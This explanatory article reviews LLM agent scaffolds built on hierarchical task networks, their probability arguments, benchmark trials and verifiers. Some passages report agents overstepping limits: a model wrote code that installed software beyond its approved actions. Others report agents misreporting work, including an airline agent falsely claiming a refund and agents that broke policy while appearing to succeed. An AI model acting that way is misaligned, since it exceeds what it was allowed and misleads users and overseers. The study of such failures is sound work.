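ProcLLM's program decides the order of tasks and tracks progress, which the basic agent loop leaves to the model. The context includes the current task and its effect, but not the rest of the stack. The model's notes contain the specification of the whole problem, but the model doesn't need to work out what comes next.

The network can also supply a strategy. In the blocks-world benchmark, the model has to write a plan for rearranging stacks of blocks into a given tower. The human-written network has the model take notes on the rules and the request, work out how to unstack all the blocks, and then write the full plan. Once every block is on the table, building the tower from the bottom up is easy. This strategy, which a person worked out in advance, probably helps the model more than the order of the steps alone.

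The model still makes most of the decisions within each task. It has to interpret the instruction, including vague parts such as whether a flight is "consistent with request preferences". It also chooses which files to read, writes and debugs the code, and decides what to put in its notes. Hsiao and colleagues accept that some planning remains at this level, but argue that planning a small task is easier than planning the whole job. In their trials, the models succeeded more often with a network than without one.

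The model also decides when to check, since the program runs a check only on request. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha, 2026) describes an HTN agent whose goals each carry one condition for success and another for being unachievable. The agent evaluates these conditions when events might affect the goal, so it can drop a goal that has come true by luck before the plan is finished. A program can evaluate these conditions with little computation because they are logical expressions. ProcLLM's effects are English sentences, so checking them after every action would add a second model call to every cycle.

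The network controls the order of the tasks but not the order of the model's actions. The model may write to any of its three files at any time, so it could write a complete answer during the first task. The program doesn't enforce the instruction to focus on the current effect.

### Comparison with an HTN planner

ProcLLM's methods have no preconditions and the program takes the first match, so nothing the model discovers can change which method it gets. Rizzo and colleagues describe an agent whose methods do have preconditions. It controls a simulated rescue boat that looks for tsunami survivors along the coast of an island, and the preconditions determine which of two methods it uses to explore a coast. The boat goes around the whole perimeter if it hasn't explored the coast yet, and surveys only the rest if it has already explored part of it.

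The blocks world shows the same thing on a smaller scale. One published answer from ProcLLM begins with a stack of black, green, cyan, blue and purple blocks, from top to bottom. The goal is a tower with cyan at the bottom and blue directly on it. Following the network, the model first moves everything to the table, and its plan has 18 actions. *HTN Representation and Planning* (Nau, 2025) gives a procedure for the same kind of puzzle that checks the state before each move. It moves a block straight to its final place if possible, and otherwise to the table. Cyan is already on the table when blue becomes free, so blue can go directly onto it. This saves putting blue down and picking it up again, and the plan has 16 actions. Nau notes that this procedure can be written as methods for an HTN planner.

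ProcLLM doesn't search either. When the traveller with $600 could not afford a hotel, SHOP went back and chose a cheaper flight. ProcLLM would have removed the outbound flight from its stack by then and has no way to put it back. While working on the hotel, the model could still notice the problem and replace the flight in its notes, which it can rewrite at any time. But nothing in the program requires this, and the checker for the hotel task might not detect the problem.

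Nau (2025) points out in *Acting with HTNs* that an agent that is already acting cannot return to an earlier state, which is generally a good reason not to copy SHOP's search. The reason is weaker in this benchmark because the model only looks up flights and writes down its choices, so a program could save a copy of the notes before each task and restore it later.

Another scaffold keeps the planner but gives the model much less to do. *HTN Planning as a Coordination Layer for Multi-Server MCP Tool Orchestration* (Jacopin, Jacopin and Takahashi, 2026) uses an HTN planner to write out the whole sequence of tool calls before any of them runs. The language model receives the goal, calls the planner, and then calls a program that executes the plan. An agent that chooses eight tool calls one at a time needs nine model calls, whereas this design needs two for a plan of any length. Jacopin and colleagues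 ran one eight-step plan three times on live biological databases and got the same steps in the same order each time. They did not run a language-model agent on the same job, so they don't show which approach gets better results.

Their design suits jobs where the same steps should happen every time, such as laboratory protocols. It suits the trip less well because, when one step needs a result from an earlier one, the program extracts it by a fixed rule, such as taking the first item in a list of search results. The program might therefore book whichever flight the database listed first. ProcLLM requires a model call in every cycle, but this lets the model read the list and compare it with what the traveller asked for.

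### Planning or a fixed procedure

Hsiao and colleagues describe ProcLLM as a system that alternates between HTN planning and carrying out tasks. It does very little planning in the travel network, because each task there has exactly one entry, with no preconditions. The order of all eight tasks is therefore fixed before anyone submits a request, and a trip from Missoula to Dallas goes through the same tasks as one from Detroit to San Diego.

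The tasks in the published networks don't have variables either. In a benchmark about moving military units around a map, the network has separate entries for "move group 1", "move group 2" and "move group 3", so a fourth group would need a fourth entry. By comparison, Jacopin and colleagues' planner produced a plan of 55 actions for 4 samples in a simulated laboratory protocol, and one of 611 actions for 96 samples.

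*Deliberative Acting, Online Planning and Learning with Hierarchical Operational Models* (2020) describes an engine called RAE, which carries out tasks by breaking them down with methods as it goes. RAE can call a planner to help it choose a method, but it can also run in a "purely reactive mode (without planning)", which is a closer description of what ProcLLM does. In this mode, RAE takes the first applicable method that it hasn't yet tried. ProcLLM is simpler because it doesn't check whether a method is applicable or keep track of which ones it has tried.

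"Fixed procedure" is therefore the more accurate name for the system as tested, and Jacopin and colleagues themselves say that the plan in their main demonstration is largely linear. This isn't a criticism of the design, since many jobs do have a fixed procedure. But the experiments test only whether a model does better when a program gives it one task at a time and checks each result, not whether choosing between methods or searching helps.

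The JSON format would also let an author add a second entry for a task and give both entries preconditions. The program could test these when the task reached the top of the stack, much as SHOP2 does. If the preconditions were English sentences like the effects, a model would have to judge them too, and its errors would sometimes lead the program to choose the wrong method.

### Why the network cannot replace a sandbox

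Hsiao and colleagues limited the model's read and write actions to a list of approved files. They put no limits on the code it could write, so that it could find its own solutions. In one run, the model wrote a script that needed Python libraries missing from the machine. Instead of switching to an available library, it added code that tried to install the missing ones.

The file list couldn't prevent this because it applied only to the model's own actions. Writing to `solver.py` was an approved action, and the environment then ran whatever the file contained. Unless something else restricts it, a script like this can open other files, use the network or change the software on the machine.

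The task network couldn't prevent the installation either. It specifies which task the model should work on and what the result should be, and a script that installs a library while finding a flight is consistent with both. The checker wouldn't detect the installation, because it reads only the effect files, which for the outbound flight are the notes, the specification and the request. Nobody had asked the model to cause harm, and it apparently installed the library just to get its script to run. Hsiao and colleagues conclude that restrictions in a prompt, or even in a task network, don't sufficiently guard against unintended behaviour, and that anyone repeating their work should use a careful sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can reach.

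## Why splitting a task should raise success, and what trials show

Hsiao and colleagues offer a short probability argument for why an agent should do better with a task network. The argument has gaps, but examining them helps identify which features of a scaffold could raise success. They found large gains in their trials, though the network changed several of these features at once.

### The probability argument

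A language model picks its output partly at random, so each possible action has some probability in a given context. The probability that the model takes one particular sequence of *n* actions is the product of the probabilities of the individual actions:

*P*(*a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ) = *P*(*a*₁ | *C*₁) × *P*(*a*₂ | *C*₂) × … × *P*(*a*ₙ | *C*ₙ)

*C*ᵢ is the context for action number *i*, and *P*(*a*ᵢ | *C*ᵢ) is the probability that the model picks *a*ᵢ in that context. Small error rates compound quickly. If a job takes 40 actions and the model gets each one right with probability 0.98, it gets all 40 right with probability 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45. At 0.99 per action, the probability of getting all 40 right is 0.67.

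The argument has three premises:

1. The job succeeds if the model picks the right action every time, so the product above is the probability of success.
2. The right action becomes more likely when the program narrows the context to the current subtask. In symbols, *P*(*a*ᵢ | *C*′ᵢ) > *P*(*a*ᵢ | *C*ᵢ), where *C*′ᵢ is the narrower context.
3. Subtasks are independent. The model's chance of completing one depends only on whether its preconditions hold, and not on anything else that happened earlier.

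If all this is true, the model is more likely to complete each subtask, which raises every factor in the product and therefore the chance of completing the whole job. Hsiao and colleagues present the claim about context as a hypothesis and describe independence as a standard assumption in planning.

### Splitting alone changes nothing

Suppose we group the 40 actions into eight subtasks of five. The model completes each subtask with probability 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904, and all eight with probability 0.904⁸ ≈ 0.45. This is the same as before, because grouping the factors doesn't change their product. For splitting to help, the program has to do something different for each subtask. It can change the context so that the success rate per action rises from 0.98 to 0.99, or check each result and have the model redo the subtasks that failed.

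Hsiao and colleagues write that decomposition helps when the probability of completing the full task is less than the product of the probabilities of completing the subtasks. For a single agent, these two quantities are equal if each subtask's probability is conditional on success in the earlier subtasks. The inequality can therefore hold only if the two quantities are for different agents, one with a network and one without, and experiments are needed to show whether it does.

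The product also understates success, because it covers only one sequence of actions and many others may work too. For example, an agent might search for the outbound flight first half the time and the return flight first the other half, and make no mistakes. Each sequence would have a probability of 0.5, but the agent would always succeed. A network that fixed the order would raise the probability of one sequence to 1 without raising the success rate.

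The probability of success is the sum of the probabilities of every sequence of actions that works, including those with wasted steps and corrected mistakes. In the run from Detroit to San Diego, the model reread a file and opened an output that was already in its context, and neither did any harm. For most jobs, 0.45 is therefore a lower bound, and it is exact only when a single wrong action makes the job fail.

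### Checking and retrying

Checks and retries can raise success even if the model gets no better at any single step. The table shows the probability of finishing a job with eight subtasks when each attempt at a subtask succeeds with probability 0.9.

| Checks and retries | One subtask ends correctly | All eight do |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| Perfect check after each subtask, one retry | 0.99 | 0.92 |
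| Check that passes 30% of wrong results, one retry | 0.963 | 0.74 |
| Perfect check, one retry, but the model can never do 5% of subtasks | 0.947 | 0.65 |

With a perfect check and one retry, a subtask fails only if both attempts fail, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. In the third row, the checker passes all correct results but also 30% of wrong ones. It catches 7 of the 10 failures in every 100 first attempts, and the retry fixes 90% of those, or 6.3. The remaining 3.7 failures per 100 subtasks lower the probability of finishing the job to 0.74, compared with 0.92 for a perfect check.

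In the last row, the failure rate on a first attempt is still 10%, but half of these failures would recur on every retry, perhaps because the model has misread a tool's documentation. Retrying can fix only the other half, so even a perfect checker helps less than the flawed one in the row above.

The timing of the checks also matters. With one perfect check at the end of the job and one retry of the whole thing, the probability of finishing is 1 − 0.57² ≈ 0.68. The agent would also have to redo between four and five subtasks on average, compared with less than one if it checked after each. So even if splitting a task doesn't improve the model's performance, it gives the program more places to catch an error before much work has to be redone.

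These figures assume that the subtasks are independent, but a shared budget makes them dependent. The traveller with $600 can book a nonstop flight that passes every flight check and still be unable to afford a hotel. The hotel subtask then fails because of the flight choice, and retrying it doesn't help. Hsiao and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that whether the assumption is sound depends on the verifier and on how strict the preconditions are. The stricter precondition suggested earlier, enough money for the whole trip, would bring the subtasks closer to independence.

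### Whether the error rate stays constant

Multiplying 0.98 by itself 40 times also assumes that the fortieth action is no harder than the first. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a similar model for AI agents in general. It assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task (a constant hazard rate), with task length measured by how long a person would take. Each agent then has a half-life, the length of task it completes half the time. Under this model, an agent with a half-life of one hour would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 20 minutes.

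Ord has since concluded that the hazard rate for AI agents probably declines as a task goes on. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that differences between tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent fails on 1% of the steps in easy tasks and 5% of the steps in hard ones, and half its tasks are of each kind. Its average failure rate at the start is 3% per step. After 40 steps, it has failed most of the hard tasks, so most of the surviving runs are on easy ones and the average has fallen to about 1.6%, even though the agent has not become more reliable within any task. A per-step error rate estimated from benchmark scores is therefore a risky basis for predicting how much a task network would help.

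Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured the error rate within a task directly. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The experimenters supplied the plan and all the necessary knowledge, so the model only had to carry out the steps. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model tested, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its attempts, and accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

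To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. They call this self-conditioning, and suggest it happens because language models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more. With a fully corrected history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100, but their accuracy still fell when the history contained errors.

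This supports the premise about context, at least for some models. A scaffold that starts each subtask with a fresh context removes the record of earlier mistakes. Gemma3 12B performed better when Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns in its context, and a shorter window helped more. The method worked because the model needed only the latest total and the dictionary. An agent booking a trip also needs the dates and the budget, which may be much further back, so its scaffold has to store them.

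However, the effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with thinking enabled, which reason at length before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Many current agents use models of this type, so removing old mistakes may help them much less. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed published records of failed agent runs and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. They note that judging whether a step in such a run is correct is subjective, so these shares are less reliable than the results of the controlled experiment.

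### Testing a narrower context

*HiAgent* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of setting subgoals separately from the effect of trimming the context. Its agent has no task network. The model writes itself a subgoal, such as getting the tools out of a car boot, and acts until it judges that it has reached it. The scaffold then replaces the detailed record of those actions with a summary, but the model can retrieve the details if it needs them later.

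The experiments used GPT-4-turbo on five kinds of task, with a limit of 30 steps. The comparison agent kept its full history and set no subgoals.

| Task | Full history, no subgoals | HiAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Rearranging blocks | 30% | 60% |
| Moving objects between rooms | 50% | 50% |
| Changing a tyre | 10% | 60% |
| Mixing cocktails | 10% | 30% |
| Text adventure games | 5% | 10% |
| Average | 21% | 42% |

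HiAgent also used 35% less context on average and took 19% less time. The gain in success rate varied by task and was zero for moving objects between rooms, even though HiAgent halved the context there. A shorter context saves money on any task, but it does not always help the model succeed.

For the tyre task, Hu and colleagues also tested an agent that set subgoals but kept all the old detail. It succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 10% for the plain agent and 60% for HiAgent. So 30 of the 50 percentage points that HiAgent gained over the plain agent came with subgoals alone, even though the context was 13% longer than the plain agent's. Having the current objective written down apparently helps a model, whatever else is in the context. Trimming the old detail accounts for the other 20 points.

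Summary quality also seems to matter. When Hu and colleagues replaced each summary with just the last observation before the subgoal ended, success on the tyre task fell from 60% to 30%, below the 40% for the agent that kept its full history. The original summaries also record whether the model reached the subgoal, so removing them takes away a form of checking as well as information.

These differences may rest on very few problems. Every success rate for the tyre task is a multiple of 10%, which suggests that the task had ten problems, so the gap between 40% and 60% would be two problems. A second measure, the average share of goal conditions that the agent met, gives the same ranking but a smaller gap, with 39% for the plain agent, 67% with subgoals and 76% for HiAgent. Hu and colleagues report significance tests for HiAgent against the plain agent, but not against the agent with subgoals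 and full history. The evidence that the whole design helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that trimming helps.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took splitting to its limit of one step per model call. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Each call gave the model the rules, a strategy, the current arrangement of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting arrangement, which a program passed on to the next call.

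As the regrouping argument predicts, this isn't enough by itself. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the probability of making all the moves correctly is 0.999¹'⁰⁴⁸'⁵⁷⁵, which is effectively zero. But when each call covers a single move, it is cheap to ask for the same move several times. The program collects answers until one of them is *k* votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability *p* and there is only one wrong answer that it might give, the right answer wins with probability

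1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

With *p* = 0.999 and *k* = 2, the vote goes wrong about once in a million moves, so the program would finish the puzzle about 35% of the time. With *k* = 3, it goes wrong about once in a billion moves, and the program would finish about 99.9% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues used *k* = 3 with GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that does not reason at length, and solved the puzzle without error.

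Voting works best on small subtasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time would get a subtask of 1,000 steps entirely right only about once in 23,000 attempts, so the program would need a huge number of samples before several correct ones agreed. Under the assumptions of Meyerson and colleagues, the expected cost rises exponentially with the number of steps in a subtask.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but they weren't entirely. One move took 18 rounds of voting. The program discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), because such answers tended to come from faulty reasoning. This barely changed the average error rate but reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

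The Towers of Hanoi suits this approach unusually well. The prompt supplied a strategy that leaves only one correct move at each point, and a short list of disks describes the whole state. Most agent tasks have neither feature. For example, three calls that each write a script to search for flights could produce three different correct scripts, which the program could not count as matching votes. Meyerson and colleagues assume that someone has already defined the steps, and they leave open which important problems can be broken down this finely.

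Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting improved Gemma3 12B's performance on the running-total task only marginally. The result may differ from the Hanoi result because their model could see its previous answers, so an error in the history could cause the same mistake in every vote. The Hanoi program passed on only the current arrangement and the last move. If so, voting works much better when the program also limits what the model sees.

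### ProcLLM's trials

Hsiao and colleagues compared ProcLLM with and without a task network on four benchmarks. Without a network, the agent had the same files, four actions and limit of 100 cycles, but received a single task describing the end result. They also tested networks written by a model, but the results here are for those written by people.

The travel problems come from TravelPlanner, a benchmark on which GPT-4 originally succeeded 0.6% of the time. Hsiao and colleagues made it easier by keeping only trips with a single destination and asking only for two flights and a hotel, which left 43 problems. In each of the 20 recipe problems, the agent receives a list of ingredients and has to name a dish that uses only those. It can use two functions to search a database. The table gives the share of problems each model solved.

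| Benchmark | Model | No network | Hand-written network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel: outbound flight | GPT-oss 120b | 0% | 81.4% |
| Travel: both flights | GPT-oss 120b | 0% | 60.5% |
| Travel: both flights and hotel | GPT-oss 120b | 0% | 39.5% |
| Travel: outbound flight | Nemotron 70b | 2.3% | 53.5% |
| Travel: both flights | Nemotron 70b | 0% | 41.9% |
| Travel: both flights and hotel | Nemotron 70b | 0% | 11.6% |
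| Recipes | GPT-oss 120b | 0% | 25% |
| Recipes | Nemotron 70b | 50% | 80% |

The difference in the travel results is too large to be due to chance. GPT-oss 120b completed 17 of the 43 trips with the network (95% confidence interval about 26–54%) and none without it (0 to about 8%). The recipe results are less certain. If each problem counts once, the intervals for Nemotron overlap, at 30–70% without the network and 58–92% with it.

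The success rate also fell from stage to stage. GPT-oss 120b got the outbound flight right on 35 trips, the return flight as well on 26 of those, and the hotel as well on 17. If it had kept its first-stage success rate of 81.4% at every stage, it would have completed about 54% of the trips (0.814³) instead of 39.5%. Hotels may be harder to choose, or some of the flights may have left too little money for a hotel. Either explanation fits the figures, but only the second would violate the independence assumption.

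The Blocks World problems have three to nine blocks. Success fell as the problems got larger, but GPT-oss 120b still solved about 70% with the network, compared with less than 5% without it. With the network, GPT-oss 20b did much better than the 120b model without it, and often came close to the 120b model with it.

In Unit Movement, the agent controls three groups of military units on a map of connected places. It must surround a target by moving a minimum number of units to each of at least three neighbouring places. The network raised the success rate of both GPT-oss models. With ten units in each group and at least six required at each place, the 20b model with the network again beat the 120b model without it.

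Hsiao and colleagues say that smaller models benefit more, but their results don't consistently support this. On the travel problems, GPT-oss 120b gained 39.5 percentage points and the smaller Nemotron gained 11.6. In Blocks World and Unit Movement, the network slowed the decline on harder problems more clearly for the 120b model than for the 20b one. The choice of model mattered more than the network on the recipes, where Nemotron solved 50% without a network and GPT-oss 120b solved 25% with one.

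The network made each cycle slower on average, but the agent needed fewer cycles in three of the four benchmarks, so the total time did not rise much. The agent needed fewer cycles partly because, without a network, it usually failed by running through all 100. The exception was the recipe benchmark, where GPT-oss 120b without a network answered quickly and was always wrong. Hsiao and colleagues suggest that it treated the request as a question it could answer directly and ignored the database. In Blocks World, the 20b model with the network was faster and more successful than the 120b model.

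### Why the network helped

The trials do not directly test whether a narrower context helps, because Hsiao and colleagues gave the model the same kind of short context with or without a network. The network changed the stated task and effect, and indirectly what the model wrote in its notes. The agent with a network is therefore closer to Hu and colleagues' agent that set subgoals than to their agent that also trimmed its history. The network also added a check after each subtask, whereas the agent without one could ask for a check only on the final result. Either these checks or the change in the stated task and effect could explain part of the gain.

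The short context also put the unaided agent at a disadvantage, because the model lost the contents of any file it had not copied into its notes. GPT-oss 120b got stuck rereading the same two files for this reason. A basic agent loop would not have lost them, because it keeps earlier results in the context. Hsiao and colleagues say that for a benchmark like Blocks World, a developer can reduce this problem by adding notes on both files to the description of the final goal. They do not report how well the unaided agent does with these notes, so it is unclear how much of the 65-point gap in Blocks World the addition would close.

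Looping cannot explain all the gains, however. Nemotron takes notes without being told to, but it still completed none of the travel problems without a task network, compared with 11.6% with one.

Some of the networks also contain knowledge about how to solve the problem, such as the Blocks World strategy of unstacking everything first, which the unaided agent had to work out itself. A fairer comparison would put the same advice in the unaided agent's instructions. The remaining difference between the two agents would then show how much it helps to have the program control and check the steps.

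Unit Movement comes closer to this comparison. Its problem specification, which both agents had to read, already includes advice to group the units, choose an overall strategy and then move each group. The network turns this advice into separate tasks, but also sets the number of groups at three. The recipe network contains even less strategy. It has the model take notes on the problem and learn how to use the tools, then leaves it to find a dish. The gains on these two benchmarks are therefore better evidence that controlling the steps helps than the larger gain in Blocks World is.

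All the models in these trials date from 2025 or earlier, and Hsiao and colleagues simplified the travel benchmark so that the models would have some chance of success. Gains from such a low starting point may not carry over to an agent that already succeeds most of the time. *HTN-Orchestrate* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests a much stronger system, in which a model writes the network as it goes and a separate group of agents works on each subtask. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, this system answered 89.73% of the questions correctly, compared with 87.28% for a team of agents that used the same underlying model but no explicit task network. On SUPERChem, a test of scientific reasoning, it scored 73.44% and the team without the network scored 68.75%.

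The gain of 2.45 percentage points on BrowseComp is small compared with ProcLLM's, but there was little room for a larger one, and it removed about a fifth of the remaining errors. The network may not account for all of the gain, because the two systems also differ in how they assign work to agents and in whether they can restart with a new plan.

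## Checking that a subtask is done, and when a plan is guaranteed correct

The benefit of checking each subtask depends on how accurate the checks are. If a check accepts bad work, the error carries over into later tasks, and if it rejects good work, the agent may repeat a finished task until it runs out of turns. Most checks make both mistakes. ChatHTN, the planner that asks ChatGPT for help when its methods fail, uses a stricter check. Its plans are guaranteed to achieve their tasks, even when ChatGPT wrote part of them, as long as the planner's description of the world is correct.

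### Three kinds of verifier

A verifier can be a language model that judges a plain-language condition, a program that tests the result, or a symbolic test, which looks up logical facts in a description of the state. For a hotel stay from 5 to 7 March, they might look like this:

| Verifier | Condition | How it reaches a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge | "The notes name a hotel that suits the traveller's preferences" | A model reads the notes and the request |
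| Program | The hotel is in the database, and two nights cost no more than the money left | A script looks up the price and does the sum |
| Symbolic test | *booked*(hotel, 5 March) and *booked*(hotel, 6 March) | A planner looks for both facts in the state |

A model judge can handle vague conditions, but a confident false statement can mislead it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent that told a customer it had updated the reservation and refunded $686, when the database had no record of this. Such false successes made up nearly half of the failed runs in simulated airline and retail tasks. Advani asked five models from 2025 or earlier to tell false successes from real ones by reading the transcripts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, no judge scored above 0.64. The judges tended to treat confident closing messages as evidence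 of success. Deleting the closing message raised the best judge's score only from 0.58 to 0.64, and giving it the full task specification didn't help further.

These judges couldn't query the database. ProcLLM's checking model has a similar weakness, because it reads notes that the acting model wrote. If the notes give the wrong price for a flight, the checking model may have no way to detect the error.

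The wording of the condition matters too. *GAUGE* (2026) found that model judges predicted people's satisfaction with an agent's conversation almost as well as people predicted each other's ratings. But satisfaction ratings were almost no help in judging whether the agent had completed the task. Among conversations that the researchers had deliberately made worse, people gave the highest rating to one that stopped in the middle of the task.

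A program can examine the result directly, but it may test for the wrong thing. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited the checking programs of several agent benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passed, which affected 35 of the 37 tasks taken from that benchmark.

A symbolic test checks the facts in its state description without error, but it misses whatever the description leaves out. The customer-service benchmark τ-bench has a similar limitation because it mainly checks whether the final database is correct. An agent that changes a booking without the required authorisation can leave the same database as one that followed the rules. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call this a corrupt success in *Beyond Task Completion*. In their tests of three models, 27–78% of the reported successes involved some violation, such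 as breaking a policy or misinforming the customer. GPT-5 made most of these judgements, so these percentages may reflect its errors.

Even so, direct access to the state is a large advantage. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared hand-coded checks with a model judge, using the same checklist for both, on 120 runs by agents using desktop software. The coded checks matched people's verdicts on 113 runs, while the model judge matched them on 95. One reason is that the judge's screenshots showed only the visible part of a terminal, whereas the code could read the application's exact state.

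### How well models check work

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares three model judges with human verdicts on 106 runs by a web-browsing agent. Two of the judges, the WebVoyager judge and WebJudge, come from earlier work. The third, the paper's own Universal Verifier, writes a list of criteria before it sees the run, then looks for the screenshots most relevant to each criterion.

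| Judge | Model | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 8% | 31% |

With a stronger model, the two older judges accepted fewer failed runs but rejected more successful ones. The Universal Verifier followed the same pattern and rejected nearly a third of the successful runs. It still agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. Some disagreement is hard to avoid because requests are often ambiguous. If someone asks for a table through one booking site and the agent books it through another, people may reasonably disagree about whether the agent succeeded.

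Checking programs written by models also tend to reject valid solutions. Yin and colleagues had 19 models write checking programs for 222 agent tasks, then ran the programs on hidden solutions that included valid alternatives, ordinary mistakes and attempts to cheat. GPT-6 Astra scored highest when all the models used the same scaffold. Its programs rejected 94.6% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 67.4% of the valid ones. For tasks that depended on the state of an environment, such as a customer database, the models' programs accepted an average of 27.7% of valid solutions.

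Most of these false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to a task. In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra's program rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of permitted tools left out a harmless query that only reads a customer's dispute history. The models could test their programs before submitting them, but in the cases Yin and colleagues examined, the models either used test solutions based on the same mistaken assumption as the program or never got a correct solution to pass. Yin and colleagues suggest testing a new check both on a correct solution and on other solutions the task allows, though they haven't measured how much this helps.

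Models are also worse at finding their own mistakes. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, Sudoku and factual questions. They measured a checker's usefulness as the share of accepted answers that are correct, minus the share of all answers that are correct. Suppose a model answers 60% of problems correctly and the checker accepts 90% of its correct answers. If the checker also accepts 80% of the wrong answers, 63% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 3 percentage points. If it accepts 30% of the wrong answers, the gain is 22 points.

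The gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when it checked answers from a different model family. Models tended to accept wrong answers that resembled their own. Reasoning models gained especially little from checking themselves, perhaps because they already check their work while solving the problem. Qwen3 models, for example, checked their own work in 96% of their answers.

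*Verification Mirage* (2026) found a similar bias in questions about medical images. All six models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, even though they didn't know which model had written each one. A scaffold should therefore use a checking model from a different family if it can. Even then, stronger models' errors may be harder to find. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tested checks on mathematical proofs, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all found errors more easily in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, than in the work of the other two.

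### ChatHTN on a package delivery

A planner can check whether a plan is valid by simulating it, without relying on a model's answer. This matters because language models can propose plans that are impossible to carry out. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) gave 50 planning problems in plain English to four older models without extended reasoning, including GPT-4o, and checked the answers against hidden formal descriptions. Depending on the prompting method, 46–64% of the plans for solvable problems contained an impossible action.

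Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues added a critic to a version where the models acted one step at a time. The critic was a second call to the same model that reviewed each proposed action. Impossible actions ended 66% of the runs with the critic and 67% without it. Across the whole study, the models recognised that a problem was unsolvable in only 32 of 360 attempts.

ChatHTN uses a model to suggest steps and a planner to test them. It follows SHOP's procedure with two additions:

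- If no method for a compound task leads to a complete plan, it asks ChatGPT for a sequence of primitive tasks to replace the compound task. It backtracks only if this fails too.
- Whenever it replaces a compound task, whether with a method's subtasks or with ChatGPT's sequence, it puts a verifier task after them.

A verifier task is an action that changes nothing. Its preconditions are the intended effects of the compound task before it, so the planner can't continue until those effects are true. Compound tasks normally have no effects in HTN planning, so the intended effects have to be written for ChatHTN.

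Muñoz-Avila and colleagues illustrate this with a package that has to travel by truck to an airport, by plane to a second airport, and by truck to its destination. The library has methods for truck transport but none for plane transport.

| First task on the list | What the planner does | Where the package is afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver the package | Replaces it with truck, plane and truck transport, and a verifier for the delivery | Starting point |
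| Truck transport | Uses a method: load, drive, unload, verify | First airport |
| Plane transport | Finds no method and asks ChatGPT for steps | First airport |
| ChatGPT's steps | Simulates each action in turn | Second airport |
| Verifier for plane transport | Confirms that the package is at the second airport | Second airport |
| Truck transport | Uses a method: load, drive, unload, verify | Destination |
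| Verifier for the delivery | Confirms that the package is at its destination | Destination |

The planner gets ChatGPT's steps with two prompts. The first contains the available actions as Python functions, the task's preconditions and effects, the current state, and instructions to break the task down step by step without inventing actions. The second repeats this information, adds ChatGPT's reply, and includes instructions to match each step to an available action. The answer must list one action per line, without explanation, in a form the planner can read, such as `loadTruck(truck1, pck, src)`. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues found that two smaller requests worked better than one large one.

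If ChatGPT's instructions to the planner include loading a plane that is at the wrong airport, the loading action's precondition fails. If they omit unloading the package, every action is possible, but the verifier's check fails because the package is still on the plane. In this example, the next truck would also reveal the mistake, since it can't pick up a package that isn't there. If the flight were the last part of the journey, only a verifier would catch the mistake.

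ChatHTN also adds verifiers after methods written by people. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues were surprised to need these verifiers. The methods gave correct plans by themselves, but plans that combined them with ChatGPT's steps sometimes failed to achieve the task.

### The soundness argument

A planner is sound if every plan it returns achieves the tasks it was given. For ChatHTN, the argument is as follows:

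1. The planner adds an action to the plan only if the action's precondition holds in the simulated state. It then updates the state, so the finished plan can be carried out from beginning to end.
2. Whenever the planner breaks down a compound task, it puts a verifier immediately after the subtasks.
3. The planner returns a plan only when the task list is empty, so it must have passed every verifier.
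4. A verifier passes only if the task's intended effects are true, and it doesn't change the state. The effects were therefore true as soon as the last subtask ended.
5. The next task starts from that state, and the same reasoning applies to it. By repeating this to the end of the list, we can show that the plan achieves every task.

None of these steps depends on where the subtasks came from. If ChatGPT suggested actions at random, the planner would find a plan less often, but it would still never return one that fails to achieve its tasks.

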